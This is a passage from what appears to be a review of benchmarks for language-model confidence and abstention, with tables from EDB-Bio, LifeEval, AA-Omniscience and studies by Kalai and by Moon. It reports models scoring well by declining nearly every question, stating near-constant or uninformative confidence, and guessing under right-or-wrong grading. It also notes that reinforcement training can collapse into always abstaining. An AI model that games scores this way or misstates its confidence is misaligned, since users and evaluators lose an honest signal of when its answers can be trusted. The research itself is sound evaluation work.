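| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.704 | 0.270 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.773 | 0.032 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
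| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, numerical output only | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Both commercial models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but neither beat the constant forecaster on the Brier score. Igoe and colleagues describe the scores as comparable to the constant forecaster's, which understates the gap, since the 95 per cent intervals for both models lie entirely above 0.25. In Murphy's split of the Brier score, Claude Opus 5 lost more through poor reliability (0.079) than it gained from resolution (0.050).

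Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that their stated probabilities were too low. This is different from hedging, because a model that gives a hypothesis a 10 per cent chance is fairly sure that it is false.

The low numbers may partly reflect sound knowledge of biology. Only about 9 per cent of the measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, and only about 10 per cent of the gene and cell pairs in the growth data involve a gene the cells need. Igoe and colleagues chose their hypotheses so that half were true, and the ordinary prompt didn't mention this. A model that expected most such hypotheses to fail, as they do in the source data, would give probabilities that were too low for the test. The results fit this explanation. The commercial models' calibration errors were between 0.27 and 0.33 in those two areas, but 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.08 for Claude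 Opus 5 on genetic variants, where the source catalogue contains mostly positive findings. In that area Claude Opus 5 did beat the constant forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.202.

One remedy is to tell the models the base rate. When Igoe and colleagues instructed them to start from a prior of 50 per cent, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse. The instruction therefore changed how the models judged individual hypotheses, rather than only shifting every number by the same rule. An evaluator who measured only calibration would have counted this prompt as a success.

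Rescaling worked better. It lowered Claude Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 and barely changed its AUROC. But it needs labelled examples from the same area of biology, so a scientist using a new kind of experiment couldn't apply it straight away.

Training improved both calibration and discrimination. Igoe and colleagues rewarded two versions of Ibis0 according to the Brier score of their stated probabilities. They trained the third, which outputs a number directly instead of writing text, with a logarithmic score. The version that answers at once had a Brier score 0.140 better than that of the untrained Qwen3. Rescaling Qwen3's probabilities would have achieved 0.102 of that improvement. The rest came from better judgement about which hypotheses were true, as the rise in AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77 confirms. Some of the test answers, including more than half of those on genetic variants,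 had appeared as evidence in the training data, but removing them changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

Igoe and colleagues also trained the numerical version on two areas and tested it on the third. It kept between 58 and 86 per cent of the improvement in reliability, but almost none of the improvement in resolution. Half the hypotheses in every area were true, so the model could have learned only that about half of all hypotheses are true, and nothing that helped it judge the new ones. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this deliberate balance may explain the result. Other methods could also look well calibrated on a new subject if its base rate matches that of their training data.

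### Whether each update is the right size

EDB-Bio also presents its evidence one piece at a time, so an evaluator can see how much each piece changes a model's probability. The size of that change is close to what a prompt for Bayesian updating is meant to control.

Igoe and colleagues measure each movement by the change in the odds:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

The unit for measuring updates is the deciban. If a model moves from 50 to 80 per cent, its odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a change of about 6 decibans. An evaluator can collect many updates of this size and compare them with cases in which a model started from a similar belief and hardly moved. If the updates were the right size, the odds that a hypothesis is true should be four times as high in the cases where the model updated as in the cases where it hardly moved. If they are only twice as high, a difference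 of 3 decibans, the models overreacted and should have moved to about 67 per cent.

Igoe and colleagues summarise this comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and the example above has a slope of 0.5. Every model they tested had a slope below 1. The untrained Qwen3, answering at once, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0, also answering at once, had a slope of 0.89 and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. The commercial models fell between these two. The numerical version of Ibis0 had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so good final forecasts don't guarantee that the updates leading to them are the right size.

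Some of the apparent overreaction is noise. Models that write their probabilities generate text with some randomness, so a stated probability can change without any reason in the evidence, which pushes the slope towards zero. This noise can't explain the 0.41, because the numerical version gives the same output every time.

Like other measures of calibration, the slope can improve without the model learning anything about which evidence to trust. If an instruction made a model halve all its log-odds, every update would be half as large and the slope would double, from 0.5 to 1 in the example. The same study includes a second measure that halving every update would not change. Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on a hypothesis, and Igoe and colleagues checked whether the more relevant kinds produced larger updates. The correlations were modest, ranging across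 the three areas from 0.18 to 0.37 for Ibis0 answering at once and from 0.09 to 0.19 for the numerical version.

Beliefs should also not depend on the order in which evidence arrives. In the numerical version, models gave about 1 deciban of extra weight to evidence that came first. Reasoning before answering reduced this bias by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0.

Igoe and colleagues also used Ibis0's probabilities to choose which experiment's result to reveal next. Their procedure calculated how much each candidate was expected to reduce uncertainty, and its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as that of the best model asked to choose directly. The comparison favors the procedure because information gain was measured using the beliefs of Ibis0's numerical version, the same model that made the choices. When Igoe and colleagues asked Ibis0 to pick an experiment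 directly, it did no better than the other models, so its better probabilities helped only when a separate calculation used them.

### Easy and hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a preregistered plan. On average the models were 88 per cent confident and 79 per cent right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and when judging whether a given answer was false. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

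This looks like the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have documented since the 1970s. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But Michael and colleagues compared the sets after seeing the results, and logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty. They built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone.

Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the exact chance that any guess will succeed, so the evaluator can compare each stated probability with a known one instead of waiting for deaths or grouping thousands of answers. Widening the margin makes the question easier without otherwise changing the task.

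With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent and their real chance of success was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5 per cent and their real chance was 92.0 per cent. Their confidence rose by 46 points when it should have risen by 82.

A forecaster who said 53 per cent every time on LifeEval would be close to perfectly calibrated overall, but far too confident about the one-year margin and far too doubtful about the 20-year margin. This is a pure case of the hard-easy effect. The models fell between this forecaster and one whose confidence fully adjusted to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence grew as questions got harder, on a scale where constant confidence would give a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty.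 The five models that their makers describe as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.168. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real chance of success, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

LifeEval is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues also left out 54 responses across their tests in which models wrote phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no way to score them. The results therefore describe only stated percentages.

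Breaking down results by difficulty can reveal a constant forecaster only if accuracy changes with difficulty. Suppose a model estimates how many species belong to various bird genera, families and orders, and states 70 per cent confidence every time. If it is right 70 per cent of the time at each level, it will look well calibrated both overall and at every level.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested 12 models on a standard set of tasks and a harder one. The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on the harder tasks for every model, and the average gap rose from 20 to 42 percentage points. The Claude model went from slight underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence.

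The choice of questions can therefore decide whether a method appears to improve calibration. Suppose a prompt did nothing except lower every confidence by 10 points. On LifeEval, it would shrink the average gap on the hard questions, which use a one-year margin, from 25 points to 15, but widen the gap on the easy questions, which use a 20-year margin, from about 12 points to 22.

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) also varies difficulty within a question, using a quiz game. Each question is a series of clues to the same answer, starting with the hardest, and players try to answer correctly as early as they can. Sung and colleagues held live contests between people and models and collected 1,749 records of when the teams answered, how confident they were and whether they were right. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated. A more capable model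 therefore won't necessarily be better at judging when it is ready to answer, although the models in these contests are now well over a year old.

### Long answers and reasoning traces

Most of these tests ask for a short answer. In practice, people often want to know a model's confidence in the conclusion of a long argument, where a mistake in one step can invalidate everything after it.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. Responses to GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, averaged 2,403 tokens. The researchers scored four measures of confidence on the same responses, so that differences between the measures couldn't come from differences between the answers.

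Stated percentages did badly. Models repeatedly gave the same few high numbers, and in models trained to follow instructions, these numbers had no visible relation to accuracy. Some reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on the hardest questions. Asking a model whether its own answer was true and measuring the probability of the word it chose worked no better than asking for a percentage.

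Agreement between ten repeated answers was well calibrated across models and question sets, but measuring it requires ten answers per question instead of one, and the answers must be easy to match. This matters for testing any reasoning method, because a model's behaviour over several attempts may still show where it is unsure when its stated percentage is uninformative.

Since near-constant confidence can still earn a low ECE, Müller and colleagues show the full spread of confidence next to each ECE.

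In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 records of step-by-step reasoning from six open models, on questions from medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.603, an ECE of 0.279 and a Brier score of 0.307. That Brier score is worse than a model would get by always stating 50 per cent confidence.

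They then trained more than ten kinds of estimator to predict from the reasoning whether an answer was right. The best AUROC was 0.672, from an estimator that read the whole text. The best ECE was 0.148 and the best Brier score 0.208, each from a different estimator. These estimators learned from questions with known answers, so simple rescaling might have achieved part of their advantage in calibration. The gain in AUROC, which rescaling can't provide, was much smaller. On questions that models got right 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster that always said 70 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.21, so some of the scores that look respectable here may reflect little skill.

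A separate language model marked the open-ended answers. The six models tested had between 4 and 33 billion parameters, so the scores may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. But the results agree with those of Müller and colleagues on the main point, that a long chain of reasoning doesn't by itself make the percentage at the end informative.

### Rewording the prompt

If a percentage reflects a model's uncertainty about a claim, trivial changes to the prompt shouldn't alter it. Xia and colleagues tested this on 11 models with ten measures of confidence. They kept each question fixed and reworded the instruction in ten ways, for example by replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question". They calculated how much a model's confidence varied across prompts that produced the same answer.

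A confidence measure can be fairly well calibrated and still vary with the instruction. On SciQ, a set of science questions, confidence based on the probability of the model's whole answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, against 0.15 for stated percentages. But when the instruction changed, that confidence had an average standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 1 point for stated percentages. On PopQA, which asks about more and less famous people and things, stated percentages varied by about 2 points.

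That steadiness across prompts is less reassuring because stated confidence also barely changed with the answer. Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. Two different answers to a factual question usually can't both be right, so a model that assessed its answers should often rate them differently. Stated confidence differed by only 3 points more between different answers than between equivalent ones on SciQ, and by 7 points more on PopQA. The Brier score for stated confidence on PopQA was 0.59, more than twice what a constant 50 per cent would get.

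A forecaster that always gives the same probability would be perfectly stable too, so an evaluator testing whether a method gives stable confidence also has to check that the confidence changes when it should.

The wording changes that Xia and colleagues tested were mild, and none asked for a different style of reasoning or expression. Larger changes can have larger effects. When Terranova and colleagues asked for hedged answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy more than doubled. A structured method changes the prompt much more than "provide an answer" does, so the small shifts Xia and colleagues found don't imply that confidence will stay about the same under a new method.

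### Questions about future events

The questions and answers in public benchmarks may have been in a model's training data, as Michael and colleagues think likely for SciQ. A model that has memorised an answer can be both confident and right, but its score is then little evidence of how it handles questions it has to work out. If a benchmark mixes memorised and unfamiliar questions, a model could get a high AUROC just by recognising which ones it has seen before.

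ForecastBench and Prophet Arena avoid this by asking models to forecast events that haven't happened yet, so no training data can contain the answers. ForecastBench scores the forecasts with the Brier score once the outcomes are known. Questions about past events can also work, but only if the model's training data and any web pages it can search predate the outcome.

The base rate matters particularly in forecasting, because many questions ask whether something notable will happen by a deadline, and often it doesn't. If only 10 per cent of the events in a set take place, a forecaster who always says 10 per cent has a Brier score of 0.09. A model that scored 0.12 would be worse than that forecaster, even though it would be well ahead of the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50 per cent. For the same reason, Brier scores from different months are hard to compare unless the evaluator allows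 for how predictable the questions were.

Forecasting agents can also give good evidence too little weight. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes cases from BTF-2, the company's own forecasting benchmark. One question, dated October 2025, was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which implies a turnout of 1.34 million. The agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the chance of turnout above 1.3 million at 25 per cent, but more than two million people voted.

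The agent's doubt about the ratio was reasonable, but it doesn't justify the probability the agent gave. If 1.34 million was the best estimate and it could have been wrong in either direction, the chance of passing 1.3 million should have been somewhat above 50 per cent.

In another case, the agent had to judge whether the United Nations Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto by the end of the year. It identified the likely route, a US-sponsored resolution endorsing the American peace plan, and cited a precedent, but gave a probability of 8 per cent. The Council adopted such a resolution in November. The agent also gave a 10 per cent chance that the American or Venezuelan government would confirm direct contact with the other, after describing how rising tension could push them to talk. President Trump called President Maduro that November.

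FutureSearch compares this to the forecasting adage that "things don't happen", and speculates that training against overconfidence might have caused it. As in EDB-Bio, "underconfident" here means giving low probabilities to things that turned out to be true. An 8 per cent forecast is a confident prediction that the event won't happen, so a reader wouldn't recognise it as a hedge.

These cases can't show how common the problem is, because they come from an audit in which expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Any selection of bad forecasts will include low probabilities for events that happened. Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, 8 per cent of the events it gives an 8 per cent chance will happen. The audit also included the opposite mistake. The agent gave an 85 per cent chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8 per cent by the end of the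 year, and it fell by about 5 per cent. The agent had written seven paragraphs on the reasons for a fall and one bullet point on the possibility that an election would reverse it.

The cases are more useful as examples of conclusions that don't follow from the reasoning. In the New York case, the agent found a relevant base rate and did the arithmetic correctly, as a structured forecasting prompt would have required, but then ignored the result when it gave its final probability. Someone who judged the method by its intermediate steps would have rated the agent highly, so a test of calibration has to score the final probability.

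### One prompt at a time

Most of these benchmarks ask each model for its confidence in only one way. They can show that a model was overconfident on a set of questions under that prompt, but not how the result would have changed under another. EDB-Bio is a partial exception, since Igoe and colleagues ran the same models with and without the instruction about the base rate.

On LifeEval, reasoning models were much better calibrated than the others, and Michael and colleagues suggest that prompts encouraging reflection and self-criticism might improve calibration further. But the models in the two groups also differ in size and training, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Michael and colleagues also told every model to work step by step on LifeEval, and they didn't test any model there without that instruction.

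A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a method. Suppose a developer ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a new forecasting skill and reported a good ECE of 0.04 on LifeEval. Michael and colleagues measured the same ECE for the model without the skill.

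## Tests that let models decline to answer

An evaluator can also study a model's confidence by letting it decline questions and looking at which ones it answers, instead of asking it for a number. This is closer to ordinary use, where most people would rather read "I don't know" than an invented fact. But a model can do well on some of these tests by declining almost everything, much as it can look calibrated by hedging every claim.

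### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it picks a random date, and no chance if it declines.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models still make up facts partly because developers optimise them for benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave none. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

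Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8 per cent right against 20.2.

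These figures also allow a rough check on whether GPT-5-mini declined the right questions. It answered 36.8 per cent of them. If it had chosen those at random, it would have been right on about 8 per cent of the whole set, since it could get 21.8 per cent right by answering nearly everything. It was actually right on 16 per cent, so its choice of questions was about twice as good as chance. (This assumes that the instruction never to abstain didn't change the model's answers in other ways.)

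### Penalties and break-even points

The classic remedy is to deduct marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 4, the break-even point is 4/5, or 80 per cent. An answer that is 90 per cent likely to be right is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, while one that is 70 per cent likely to be right is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5.

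Test designers have usually applied such penalties without mentioning them in the prompt, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating them. The prompt gives a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Thresholds of 50, 75, 80 and 90 per cent correspond to penalties of 1, 3, 4 and 9. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its formula gives 3. The 2026 paper mostly uses an equivalent rule in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t.

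On the penalty scale, the average score per question works out as

coverage × (accuracy of the answers given − t) / (1 − t).

A model that declines every question scores zero. Any model with a negative score would have done better to decline them all, because it gave too few right answers to offset the penalties for its wrong ones.

The three responders from the scoring examples show which differences this score can and can't detect. Of their 100 claims, 60 were true, including 45 of the 50 that C rated at 90 per cent. Suppose each responder puts forward only the claims it rates above the break-even point.

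| Responder | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A: always 95% | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 160 = −100 |
| B: always 60% | 60 − 40 = 20 | 0 (declines everything) |
| C: 90% or 30% | 45 − 5 = 40 | 45 − 20 = 25 |

With a penalty of 4, a prompt that turned A into B would gain 100 points without helping the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Turning B into C would gain only 25 points, even though it requires the model to make that distinction. A penalty score therefore has the same weakness as the Brier score, because most of an improvement can come from a general increase in caution.

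Asking the same question at several stated thresholds gives more information than asking it at one. If a model answers at a threshold of 50 per cent and declines at 75, its confidence in that answer appears to lie between the two, and the evaluator learns this without asking for a percentage. B would also be easy to spot, because it would answer everything until the threshold reached 60 per cent and nothing after that. However, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state a threshold when they ask a model something.

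### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1, so the break-even point is 50 per cent. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

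The benchmark's main score, the index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

It runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This second figure is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It excludes correct answers, and every abstention increases the denominator, so a model can get a nearly perfect rate by declining to answer almost every question.

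MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, on version 1 of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the model's index score of −1 was the best in its size class and that it had earned this score by declining the vast majority of questions, which the firm called "the more honest posture".

The two published figures are enough to work out the model's accuracy, because the index equals accuracy minus the product of the hallucination rate and the share of questions not answered correctly. An index of −1 and a rate of 1 per cent give an accuracy of zero, or at most about 1 per cent after allowing for rounding in both figures. The model with the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard therefore answered almost no questions correctly. A program that declined to answer all 6,000 questions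 would score 0 on both measures, which is better than the model's score on each.

Comparable small models scored between −70 and −89, so MiniCPM5-1B would give its users far fewer false answers. This is an advantage, but it is not evidence that the model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

The larger model in the same family, MiniCPM5-2B, answers more often and scores lower on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 29 per cent of the questions and got 8 per cent of the full set right, for an index of −12. Only about 28 per cent of its attempts were right, well below the 50 per cent needed for an index of zero. Its hallucination rate was still only 22 per cent, even though most of its answers were wrong.

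Jackson and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They noted that a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in their first test. They considered such abstention rare in practice, because every model they tested had attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions. Both MiniCPM5 models attempted a smaller share than that.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, leads Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for this version with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates at 4 per cent each, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8 per cent.

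Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index mainly because it answers more questions correctly. The gap between its accuracy and its index implies that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. It didn't give a correct answer to 21 per cent, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was about 57 per cent.

How much this matters depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 4, the same responses would earn Claude Fable 5.2 only 79 − 48 = 31 points. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent would overtake it at an accuracy of about 41 per cent. Both models might answer differently if the prompt stated the heavier penalty, so this calculation can't predict the ranking on such a test. It does show that readers need accuracy and coverage to interpret either the index or the hallucination rate.

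### Frontier models under a stated threshold

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with stated thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 per cent. With one exception, the models abstained more whenever the threshold rose.

At the 50 per cent threshold, all four models scored above zero, from 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. At 75 and 90 per cent, all four scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. By the formula above, fewer than 75 per cent of the answers they gave at the 75 per cent threshold were right, and fewer than 90 per cent at the 90 per cent threshold. The models adjusted to the higher thresholds in the right direction, but not nearly enough.

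### Moon's tests of compliance

Smaller open models may not respond to the threshold at all, even when they abstain often. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three training stages of four open models with three to eight billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon used short factual questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

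Moon used the rule from the 2026 paper, which instructs the model to abstain below the threshold and states the credit for abstaining. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the share of 500 questions on which models abstained. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B are larger models that Moon tested separately.

| Models | Extra line? | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
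|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At the 75 per cent threshold, the extra line raised average abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20 to 91 per cent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points, although a model following the rule would abstain more at a higher threshold. An evaluator who tested only the 75 per cent threshold might well have concluded from the jump in abstention that the models had begun to follow the rule.

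Moon recommends that evaluations report three things: how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers.

#### How often a model abstains

Abstention rates depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Two paraphrases of the same rule, both with a 75 per cent threshold, produced abstention rates of 35 and 10 per cent. Inviting the model to say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55 per cent, and asking it to reply in a few words produced a rate of 9 per cent.

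Moon reviews other studies with similar results. *I-CALM* (Zong and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated reward for abstaining affected models' willingness to answer far more than a stated penalty for errors did. An explicit "I don't know" instruction also caused a collapse in the share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered. In October 2026, Kim and Jung reported that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. These results concern how many questions models answer, and are not evidence that the prompts improved models' choice of which questions to answer.

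It can also be hard to decide what counts as an abstention. Moon's main grader was a language model that judged the content of each reply. Under the original rule, it classed about 20 per cent of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those didn't state the abstention in their first sentence. A simpler grader that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families. On 240 replies labelled by hand, the language model matched 97 per cent of the labels and the phrase search matched 84 per cent. The choice of grader changed some of Moon's later results, so anyone who claims that a method increases abstention should explain how they counted abstentions.

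#### Whether decisions follow the threshold

A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same can't sensibly decline a question at a threshold of 50 per cent and then answer it at 90. Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds. Under the original rule, reversals affected 13.5 per cent of questions on average and up to 40 per cent for one checkpoint. Some reversals may reflect noise, and stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence, so these percentages can't be treated simply as failure rates.

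With the extra line, reversals were rare because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold. That could fit the rule if a model rated almost all its answers below 50 per cent. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50 per cent threshold, and when Moon made it answer them, it was right on 32 per cent. A model with a sound estimate of its chances should have picked out some of those right answers. An external method described below found enough good answers to cover 46 per cent of the questions at the same threshold.

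Abstention also had little room to rise above 93 per cent. But Moon found four other models that abstained between 38 and 66 per cent of the time with the extra line, an increase of at most 3.4 points.

In a further experiment, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer to a question and told it the probability that the answer was correct, so the model did not have to estimate this itself. Moon then asked the checkpoint whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70 per cent, a model that follows the rule should answer when the threshold is 50 per cent and abstain when it is 90 per cent. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

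Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, however, weren't simply failing to compare two numbers, because they gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon posed the choice without a real question. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better on the main version, with 0.46 and 0.31. Yet how often they abstained on ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold, so being able to apply the rule to a supplied probability didn't mean that they applied it to their own answers.

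The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose, so Moon's findings don't directly apply to them. Model size may not fully explain the difference, since even the two 32-billion-parameter models Moon tested barely changed how often they abstained. But the final versions of Moon's four models shared the frontier models' other failing. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, they scored lower at thresholds of both 75 and 90 per cent than they would have by always abstaining.

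### Comparing methods at equal coverage

A model that answers fewer questions will often get a larger share of them right, so comparing methods by their accuracy on answered questions is fair only when they have the same coverage, meaning they answer the same share of questions.

Suppose a model with a baseline prompt answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 60 right (67 per cent). With a new method, it answers 50 and gets 42 right (84 per cent). The evaluator should rank the baseline's answers by confidence and keep only the top 50. If 42 of those are right, the method has made the model more cautious but no better at choosing which questions to answer, and a cut-off on the baseline's confidence would have given the user the same result. If only 35 are right, the method has improved the model's choice of questions.

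Dropping baseline answers at random would be too easy a comparison, because it would leave about 33 right answers and almost any sensible method would beat that.

Kalai and colleagues' study includes a method that does better than declining at random. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's right answers from 71 to 61 per cent of questions and its wrong answers from 28 to 9 per cent. Declining the same number at random would have left about 50 per cent right and 20 per cent wrong. These results don't show whether the method also beats a cut-off on the model's own confidence, which matters because the method needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

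Moon made the harder comparison, against P(True), which is the probability that a model replies "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct. For each number of abstentions that a checkpoint made, Moon used P(True) to choose the same number of questions to decline, starting with the lowest-rated answers. Under the original rule, the checkpoints declined about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the P(True) method.

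Results varied a lot around the average. Some checkpoints chose better than P(True), and the figure ranged from about 1 to 15 depending on how Moon handled answers that changed between prompts. With the extra line, Moon found no clear difference at equal coverage, but the checkpoints answered so few questions that a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

Moon then used P(True) to apply the threshold outside the model. The model answered every question, and a separate rule recalibrated P(True) on questions with known answers and released only the answers that scored above t. In the table, the gain is the average score above always abstaining, on the scale where an abstention earns t.

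| Threshold | Extra line: coverage | Accuracy when answering | Gain | External rule: coverage | Accuracy when answering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 0.025 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 0.008 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

The external rule's design guarantees that it responds to the threshold. Its clearest advantage was at 50 per cent, where it answered more than six times as many questions. Moon attributes the gain to this higher number of answers, since the comparison at equal coverage had found no clear difference in selection. Perfect selection among the model's answers would have gained 0.237 at that threshold, so selection could have been much better.

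The external rule also needs suitable recalibration data. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it answered too many questions at the 75 per cent threshold and scored lower than always abstaining would have. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the extra line at 50 per cent. A recalibrated baseline is therefore a demanding standard for a new method only when its calibration questions resemble the test questions.

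### Training models to decline

Training might succeed where a line in the prompt fails. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduced a training approach called Reinforced Hesitation. According to Moon, a single model trained to respond to the penalty in its prompt did so only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. This is encouraging, but a higher score could come from better choices about which questions to answer, how many to answer, or both. Only a comparison at equal coverage can separate these effects.

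Training can also make a model abstain too often. Che and colleagues found in 2026 that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can collapse into always abstaining, which would give the model a hallucination rate of zero.

To test which questions a model would learn to decline, Moon trained the final version of OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, using recalibrated P(True) to decide which ones the model should answer at thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent. The trained model answered 31 per cent of test questions at the 50 per cent threshold and none at 90. At 30 per cent, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17 per cent, although a lower threshold should have led it to answer more. At 75 per cent, it answered 1 per cent and did no better than if it had always abstained.

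The trained model chose better than a policy based on surface features of the question, but no better than a policy based on how often other models got the question right, or a version trained on another model's record. Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally difficult rather than which ones it could answer itself.

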